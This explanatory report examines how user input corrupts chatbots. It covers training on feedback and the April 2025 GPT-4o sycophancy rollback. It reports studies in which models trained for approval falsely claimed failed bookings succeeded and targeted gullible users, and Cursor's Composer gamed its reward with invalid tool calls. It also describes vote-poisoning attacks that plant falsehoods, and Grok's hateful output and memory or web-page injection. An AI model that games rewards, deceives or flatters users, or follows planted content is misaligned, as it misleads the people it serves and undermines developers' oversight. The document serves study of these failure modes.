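Most of the main consumer chatbots still learn from their users, but not during conversations. OpenAI trains new versions of ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, and most of its large American competitors reserve the right to do something similar. These companies usually release new versions months apart, but the company behind the programming tool Cursor now does so every few hours. Learning from users can go wrong even when they aren't hostile. In April 2025, ordinary approval from users probably helped make ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew an update within days.

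### Whose conversations the companies use

OpenAI is much clearer about whether its chatbot learns from users than Microsoft was about Tay. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. This training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, or on business customers' data unless they opt in.

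Until 2025, Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to decide whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to accept the new terms. After that date, they had to make a choice to keep using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

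Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions can be right, since everyone sees the question but people who hurry past a pop-up tend to accept the default setting.

The widest independent review, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), draws on 28 documents from six American developers, which by some estimates together have nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. It covers policies as of May 2025, plus Anthropic's later change, so the last four rows of the table may be out of date.

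| Chatbot | Does the developer train on consumers' chats by default? | Can users refuse? | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | August 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Users choose; reviewers count this as yes | Yes | August 2026 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | May 2025 |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Unclear | May 2025 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | No clear way | May 2025 |
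| Nova (Amazon) | Probably | Not specified | May 2025 |

King and colleagues' conclusion that all six companies train on chats by default is slightly stronger than their evidence. Amazon's written policies don't mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in Nova that Amazon may use people's interactions to improve its AI models. Their table lists a way to opt out for Google, but their text says the company offers no clear one. Several policies say only that the company "may" train on chats, which the researchers take to mean that it does. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it doesn't show how much any particular model has learned from its users.

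Most of the companies exclude business customers from training by default, so the conversations they train on come largely from consumer accounts, which anyone can open, including trolls. Opting out could slightly raise the trolls' share of the remaining users. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are trolls, and half of the honest users opt out while all the trolls stay in, that share rises from 1 per cent to about 2.

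### What the policies say about filtering and delay

The filters in these policies are meant to protect privacy. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company filters or obscures sensitive data, and Microsoft told its users that it removes names, phone numbers and addresses. Filters that look for such details will not stop a troll from politely repeating a false claim.

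OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions filters for hate speech, adult content and spam, but only for material from the public internet. The company may well filter chats in a similar way. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a privacy policy covers personal data, and a developer has good reason not to explain its other defences to the people it wants to keep out.

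One of the privacy measures could make sabotage harder to detect. Anthropic separates chats and feedback from the user's ID before using them, and its *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company doesn't combine people's feedback with their other conversations. But some of the better filters in Meta's experiments judged each message partly by what else the same person had submitted. Anthropic could still do this if it replaced the ID with a random code, or if it looked for abusive accounts before separating the data. Its policy isn't detailed enough to show whether it does either.

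Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review even if users have refused to let their chats be used for training. It uses them to get better at detecting violations of its rules, which can include training models for the team that enforces those rules. Scatter Lab had planned something similar for the attacks on Luda.

None of these policies sets a minimum delay between a conversation and the training run that uses it. OpenAI's release history gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks. Anthropic's five-year limit applies to storage, so a chat could enter training years after it took place. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove what a finished model has already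 learned from it.

King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI both mention human reviewers who read conversations for model training. These reviewers could correct some of the gaslight trolls' labels if the companies asked them to look for subtle abuse, but they can read only a tiny fraction of what hundreds of millions of people type.

### How a thumbs-up enters training

Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button labels a reply as good or bad and can also add the conversation to the training data.

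If a user who has opted out of training rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also train on the whole conversation when a user rates a reply, and stores it for up to five years. Users can therefore submit a particular conversation for a company to consider for training by rating a reply in it.

A developer can train a reward model on many votes and use it to score other replies, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x, or train the chatbot on the votes directly. One direct method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from an earlier version of itself. KTO suits chatbots because most users rate one reply at a time instead of comparing two.

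Users' votes are usually only one of several influences on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT after the model has learned from a large body of text. The model first imitates examples of ideal replies. It then writes its own replies, which the company scores on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the weight given to each score affects how the chatbot behaves.

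A user might tell a chatbot that he wants to spend his savings on a plainly bad business idea. With made-up scores out of 1, an honest reply might get 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for popularity, and a flattering reply 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for popularity. If popularity counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If it counts for two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60. The developer's weighting changes the result even though the user's taste and the replies stay the same.

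### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used for most people. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT reads before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

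OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It thought the votes had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

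The two accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI was already using votes in training before the update. The first says that OpenAI teaches its models partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, as if this were routine, while the second says that the update "introduced an additional reward signal". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to be the first time the company had added such a reward. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used votes differently, for instance to choose training examples, but the company did not explain.

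It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. To measure the effect of each change, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each lacked one of them and count the flattering replies. Neither account includes such a comparison.

Neither account mentions saboteurs, and sabotage isn't needed to explain what happened. People who liked being agreed with voted honestly for replies that agreed with them. A filter for dishonest feedback would have had little reason to remove those votes, since these users were what Meta's researchers called helpers. If OpenAI's explanation is right, their votes still changed ChatGPT for people who had never rated anything. But OpenAI decided how much the votes should count.

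OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and both the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback it had just trained the model to get, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well. Meta's reward-model scores for the small versions of BlenderBot had the same weakness.

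Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the metrics than to its testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

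OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using votes, and its 2026 policy still allows it to train on rated conversations. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if the company can measure it, since someone may enjoy praise for a business plan in April and regret it in September. But by September it is hard to know which of a hundred conversations caused the regret.

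### Models trained to please simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot mainly for approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they used KTO to train the chatbot on the replies that the simulated users had rated especially high or low, then repeated the process. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

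In one kind of conversation, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails with an error that only the chatbot can see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it reported the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another kind, users talk about their problems as they would to a therapist, and some want encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, which the chatbot learned to give. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

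At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and the rest gullible. Even when just 2 per cent were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving the others proper advice. However, the users' profiles hinted at who was gullible, and this may be harder to spot in real people.

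Such a chatbot would be hard to catch in a test. If a developer tried it on 100 users chosen at random, it would behave badly with about two of them, and the average score would hardly move. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the manipulative models often did no worse on these than before the training. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

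The GPT-4o episode bore out part of this. A model trained partly on users' votes became too agreeable, and OpenAI's tests missed it. But OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had singled out vulnerable people. Users' votes also competed with other reward signals in ChatGPT's training, whereas the experimental chatbot learned mainly from simulated users' approval. The sycophancy tests OpenAI has since promised should catch a model that flatters everybody, but judging by Williams and colleagues' results, they might miss one that flatters only the people most easily harmed by it.

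### A new version every few hours

The maker of Cursor, a program for writing software, has shortened the cycle much further than the large chatbot companies. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the company describes Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step of training. Jain writes that most other companies train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

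Tab learns from whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should make a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, which is worth 0.15 points on average, but not one with a 10 per cent chance, which is worth −0.15. The real reward is more complicated, but the method appears to have worked. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted the ones it made 28 per cent more often.

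In March 2026 the company described using a similar method for Composer, a model that writes code on request and is closer to a chatbot than Tab is. Each cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards for training. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. The post about Tab describes no comparable check.

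Both methods are batch retraining with very short gaps, since each new version comes from a separate training run, though the company calls them "real-time" and "online". A prank on Composer in the morning could still affect other users by evening if it earned enough reward and the tests missed it.

In a trial, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but the company can repeat the process several times a day, so each gain may not need to be large.

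The model also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Composer uses tools when it writes code, for instance to read a file, and the company at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

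Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will notice it. This is persuasive for programming, where people who accept bad code tend to see it fail, but less so for conversation, since many of ChatGPT's real users liked its flattery.

Short cycles make a bad version easier to replace, but they can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a company releases a new version every five hours, tests each one only against the one before, and ignores any drop of less than one point. If every version is 0.2 points worse than the last, the model will lose more than six points within a week without failing a test. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one. Jackson and colleagues don't say which comparison they make, and they don't discuss malicious users.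 Cursor's users have less reason to sabotage it than Tay's users had, since they would mostly be spoiling a tool they use for work.

### Planting a falsehood with votes

The clearest test of deliberate sabotage through votes is *LLM Hypnosis*, which examined whether an attacker with only an ordinary user's access could make a model repeat a false statement in other people's conversations. The attacker could write prompts and rate the replies, but couldn't write the replies or edit the training data.

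The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small public model, and checked their results on another. In the standard set-up, they trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement.

| False content | Chosen before the attack | Chosen after the attack |
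|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, weaker version of the attack | 5% | 51% |
| An invented animal, stronger version of the attack | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |

A model that guesses between two options is wrong half the time. The weaker attack therefore mostly removed the model's preference for the truth, while the other two made it favour the falsehood. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking only such scores would not have noticed the attacks.

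The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the total. A hundred were enough to have a statistically significant effect on the financial news. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false story 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that the malicious votes all favour the same change, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them. This doesn't contradict Ni and Lai's more reassuring proof, which concerned the average loss and not the damage on a single subject.

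The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. In most of these tests, the model gave the same answer it would have given without the attack, even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were malicious. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it repeated the falsehood in 16 per cent of its answers. The exception was computer code, where only 200 malicious examples led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60 per cent of the programs it wrote. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it new information.

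The training method also mattered. With Direct Preference Optimization, a common alternative that learns from pairs of replies, the effect was about 11 per cent in the multiple-choice test and 5 per cent in free answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity.

A real attacker would also face obstacles that the experiment left out. The votes were simulated, and no filter checked them. Two hundred votes from one account, all on the same invented animal, should be easy to spot, and a limit of ten votes per account would force the attacker to open 20 accounts. At a large company, the attacker's votes would be diluted by other reward signals and by far more than 10,000 ordinary examples. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and they contacted major developers about the weakness.

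*LLM Hypnosis* and the work of Williams and colleagues demonstrate effects in the laboratory, not on chatbots that the public was using. The GPT-4o episode affected a deployed product but involved no known attack, and Cursor's two problems came from the model's own training. None of these sources documents people deliberately using votes to corrupt a current commercial chatbot.

Such a case would be hard for outsiders to recognise. If a chatbot started repeating a false claim, the claim might just as well have come from a web page in its training data, and only the developer has the records needed to trace it to users' votes.

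## How can users corrupt a chatbot that does not learn as it talks?

What users write can make a chatbot go wrong even if its model never changes, because the model reads a lot of text before each reply and any of it may come from users. In February 2023, long conversations led Microsoft's Bing Chat to give hostile and strange replies. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, publicly praised Hitler. Its developer, xAI, blamed old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

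### What a fixed model reads

A model's numerical settings stay fixed after training stops, so given the same text, it will assign the same probabilities to the next word. But it seldom gets the same text twice. Before a current chatbot answers, its software may combine the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), stored notes about the user, passages from a web search and the conversation so far. The probability of every word in the reply depends on all of this text.

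Suppose that Pip, the invented town council chatbot, now runs on a fixed language model and can search the web. A resident asks what people from Ashby are like. The chance that Pip calls them thieves might be one in 1,000 if the search returns a parish newsletter, but one in four if it returns a forum page on which 30 pranksters have called them thieves. The model is the same in both cases, and the pranksters have never talked to Pip.

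Prompt injection means planting text that a model will follow as an instruction. The forum page contains no instruction, but it still works because a model continuing a text tends to keep the text's opinions and tone.

### Long conversations with Bing

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and first opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days, testers were posting odd conversations with it. In one, the chatbot wrote "I want to be human", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire*. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes another in which the chatbot called the user an enemy and asked them to stop talking to it.

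Microsoft was more specific about the causes of Bing's problems than it had been about Tay's. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking.

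Both are plausible effects of a growing conversation. If the standing instructions run to 1,000 words and each exchange adds 200, the instructions make up half of the model's input after five exchanges but only a tenth after 45. This is only a rough guide, because models don't weigh text simply by its length. The chatbot's own replies also become part of the input, and after one sulky reply, another is a more natural continuation.

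Not every fault came from steering. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing also failed basic questions about the current year, which nobody had to provoke.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that, in Microsoft's words, "the model won't get confused". This remedy makes sense only if the problem came from the conversation, because clearing the text would not undo changes users had made to the model itself.

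The cap was far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed problems, but the company expected few people to miss the longer chats. It reported that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many testers still asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns a chat and 60 a day. It also let people choose between a more precise and a more creative tone.

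Microsoft soon raised the limit further. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported a limit of 10 turns, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported 15 and then, from 25 March, 20. Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that Microsoft moved to 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day on 1 June. When some users asked for 40 or 50 turns per conversation that autumn, a Microsoft executive replied that nobody reached 30, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023), though the users asking for more had presumably reached it.

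In January 2024 another executive confirmed that the free version, by then called Copilot, no longer had a daily limit (CentrumXP's *Microsoft Copilot bez dziennego limitu interakcji* (2024) reproduces his post). In April Microsoft removed both the daily limit and the limit per conversation for businesses with a Copilot licence. Some limit may have remained, since an unofficial reply on Microsoft's community forum, under the title *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit*, describes an unpublished one as normal. Such a limit could exist because a model can process only so much text at once.

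The short cap was temporary, and by June 2023 Microsoft was allowing conversations twice as long as those in which Bing had first misbehaved. Microsoft said it was also improving the model, but it did not publish figures on how often long conversations still went wrong. It is therefore unclear whether later versions were harder to steer or users had lost interest in trying.

### What happened to Grok in July 2025

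Grok is available as a private chat, but anyone on X can also tag its account in a post and get a public answer. The public version therefore routinely reads other people's posts. Tay worked in much the same way on the same site, then called Twitter.

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics. Grok had stated in one answer that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly, and on 17 June Musk called that answer a "major fail", according to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. On 6 July xAI published new instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

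The worst posts came two days later. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had written that children killed in the Texas floods were "future fascists", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Grok commented on the account's surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that the name was Jewish and added several stereotypes. One user then asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when somebody asked why, described camps.

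It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent rape stories. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI published its explanation on 12 July. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code that feeds Grok's account on X had added a set of outdated instructions to what the model read. They stayed active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been online, until xAI switched the account off at 3:13 pm on 8 July because of "increased abusive usage". The company wrote that the underlying language model was not involved and that its other services were unaffected.

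xAI blamed three of the added instructions in particular. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. If earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok gave matching them priority over answering responsibly or refusing. Microsoft had described a similar habit in Bing as an accident of how the model worked, but xAI had written it down as an instruction.

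xAI deleted the instructions, restructured the system and tested it again on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also promised better monitoring and more checks before release. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account had announced that xAI was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. This suggests that any earlier check on its replies had been weak or missing.

### How much was the users' doing?

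Musk's explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated". Some users tried to manipulate it by asking leading questions all day, and they could keep going until it produced something outrageous. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot might not show the full prompt.

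But trolls had been on X long before 7 July. NPR noted that Musk had reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists soon after he bought the site. Grok's instructions, however, changed overnight, and its replies changed with them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok, as Ha (2025) reported in *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*. In the Steinberg case, a troll posted the bait, but Grok produced the remark about the surname.

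xAI's experiments support this. To find the lines responsible, the company ran what engineers call ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears. If the threads stay the same and the hateful replies stop when certain lines go, those lines were necessary. Microsoft never published anything comparable about Tay. xAI published only its conclusion, though, without the number of trials or how often Grok failed with and without each line.

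The threads mattered too, because Grok did not give Nazi replies in all of them. Mowshowitz pointed out that it was still criticising Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bad instructions alone or a hostile thread alone would produce a hateful reply once in 1,000 answers, and the two together once in ten. Nearly all the hateful replies would then depend on both, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage the users caused. It is easier to decide who could have prevented them. xAI knew that hostile posts would be there and could delete its instructions at any time, whereas a user who wanted an innocent answer could do nothing.

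Two incidents earlier in 2025 had shown that instructions could do this kind of damage without trolls. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an employee for the first incident and an "unauthorized modification" for the second, then promised to prevent staff from changing the instructions without review. The July fault was introduced less than two months later through a different part of the code.

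xAI's account of July may be incomplete. It focuses on the outdated lines and passes over the instruction about politically incorrect claims that the company deliberately added on 6 July. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the scandal, so someone there evidently suspected it had contributed. Mowshowitz, writing before xAI published its explanation, didn't believe this one line could have caused so much and thought extra training was the more likely cause.

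However, extra training would probably have affected the private chat too, and by his own account the private version had not gone wrong. That fits xAI's claim that the model itself was not at fault. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, the new model xAI released on 9 July, was also allowed to make politically incorrect statements if it could support them. Yet there was no repeat on the same scale. The outdated instructions were therefore probably the main cause, and the deliberate ones may have contributed. Neither set of instructions could have produced such posts if the model had never read anything like them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content from its training data.

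### The meme that came back through search

Grok 4 soon had a related problem. When someone asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found jokes and news about the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". When asked "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, so that its answer would agree with theirs. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of both faults. The company changed Grok 4's instructions to stop them.

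The surname case is one of the clearest examples of a chatbot being corrupted by content it reads while answering. By then xAI had deleted the July instructions and released a different model, but the meme was still on the web, where thousands of people had been repeating it. A harmless question about the chatbot's surname was enough to make the chatbot repeat it too. Nobody seems to have planned this. Someone who wanted to plant a falsehood would need a page that ranks well for a question few other pages answer, such as what a chatbot's surname is.

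Public posts can also carry text from one conversation into another. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint from a user called Pliny the Liberator that Grok had tagged him in somebody else's thread and mentioned a prompt-injection trick he had played on it earlier that day. Grok may have found his posts by searching, but this is one anecdote, and Grok's explanation doesn't count as evidence, because chatbots can't reliably report how they produce their replies.

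Chatbots get recent facts from the web, so developers can't solve this by cutting them off from it. In the post that discussed Bing's odd behaviour, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much text from search results for questions about things like financial reports. The extra text should make the figures more accurate when the sources are good, but it also gives whoever writes the sources more influence over the answer.

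xAI's later difficulties with Grok were partly of another kind. Digital Watch's *xAI issues apology over Grok's offensive posts* mentions that the European Commission ordered X to keep its records on the chatbot, amid concerns about sexualised deepfakes and Holocaust denial. A user who asks for a fake sexual image and gets one has elicited it, and no corrupted source is needed.

### False notes in memory

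Clearing the conversation, Microsoft's remedy for Bing, does not clear the notes in a chatbot's long-term memory.

A short note, like BlenderBot 3's about a black cat, can lose the tone of the original conversation. If a resident sarcastically tells Pip that everyone from Ashby is a thief, Pip might store "User believes people from Ashby are thieves". When the resident asks for directions to Ashby market three months later, Pip gives them and advises him to hide his wallet. He has forgotten the joke by then, so he doesn't know why Pip gave him that advice.

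The false note can also come from somebody else, such as a relative who borrows his phone. Or he might ask Pip to summarise a web page. If the software lets Pip save notes from what it reads, a sentence written by a stranger could end up among the facts about him and influence every later conversation.

A false note can reach one person or many, depending on how the developer has arranged the memory. If each resident has a separate memory, a false note in one doesn't affect what Pip tells his neighbour. If the council gives its whole staff a shared memory, so that Pip can remember decisions and procedures, one false note can mislead all of them. A shared memory that updates during conversations is therefore close to online learning, even though the model's settings never change.

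The note is easy to remove once somebody has found it. Users can delete it if the chatbot shows them its notes, and if the developer records where each note came from, staff can remove everything taken from a bad page at once. Noticing the problem is much harder, especially if the note only occasionally affects an answer.

### Compared with corrupted training

The cases differ mainly in who gets the bad replies and what it takes to stop them.

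| Source of the trouble | Example | Who gets the bad replies | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Bing Chat, February 2023 | The person in it | Starting a new conversation |
| A stored note | Pip and Ashby market (invented) | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Deleting the note |
| Posts in a public thread | Grok, July 2025 | People who ask in that thread, with an audience | Changing how the chatbot uses the posts |
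| Web pages | Grok 4's surname | Anyone whose question leads to the page | Excluding the page or changing the instructions |
| The developer's instructions | Grok, May 2025 | Potentially everyone | Correcting the instructions |
| Training on feedback | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Potentially everyone | Restoring an older model or retraining |

Corrupted training usually affects more people than a corrupted conversation or saved note, and users can't escape it by starting a new conversation. But it isn't always harder to reverse. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o in about a day because it still had a copy, while xAI could not remove what had appeared on the web since 8 July and had to work around it. A false web page can outlast several versions of a model, and if a developer later trains on pages like it, the model can learn the falsehood too.

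Instructions are the quickest part of a chatbot to change. Fortune (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, co-founder of a non-profit that explains AI to the public, on how fast a new system prompt can alter a chatbot without a full update. The Decoder, reporting on tests by the New York Times, wrote that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so instructions could not fully override the model's training.

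A developer can also investigate these faults far more easily than corrupted training. If it has kept the text the model read before a bad reply, it can remove one post, note or instruction at a time and rerun the same model in minutes. To test in the same way whether a group of users' votes had made a model worse, it would have to retrain the model without those votes.
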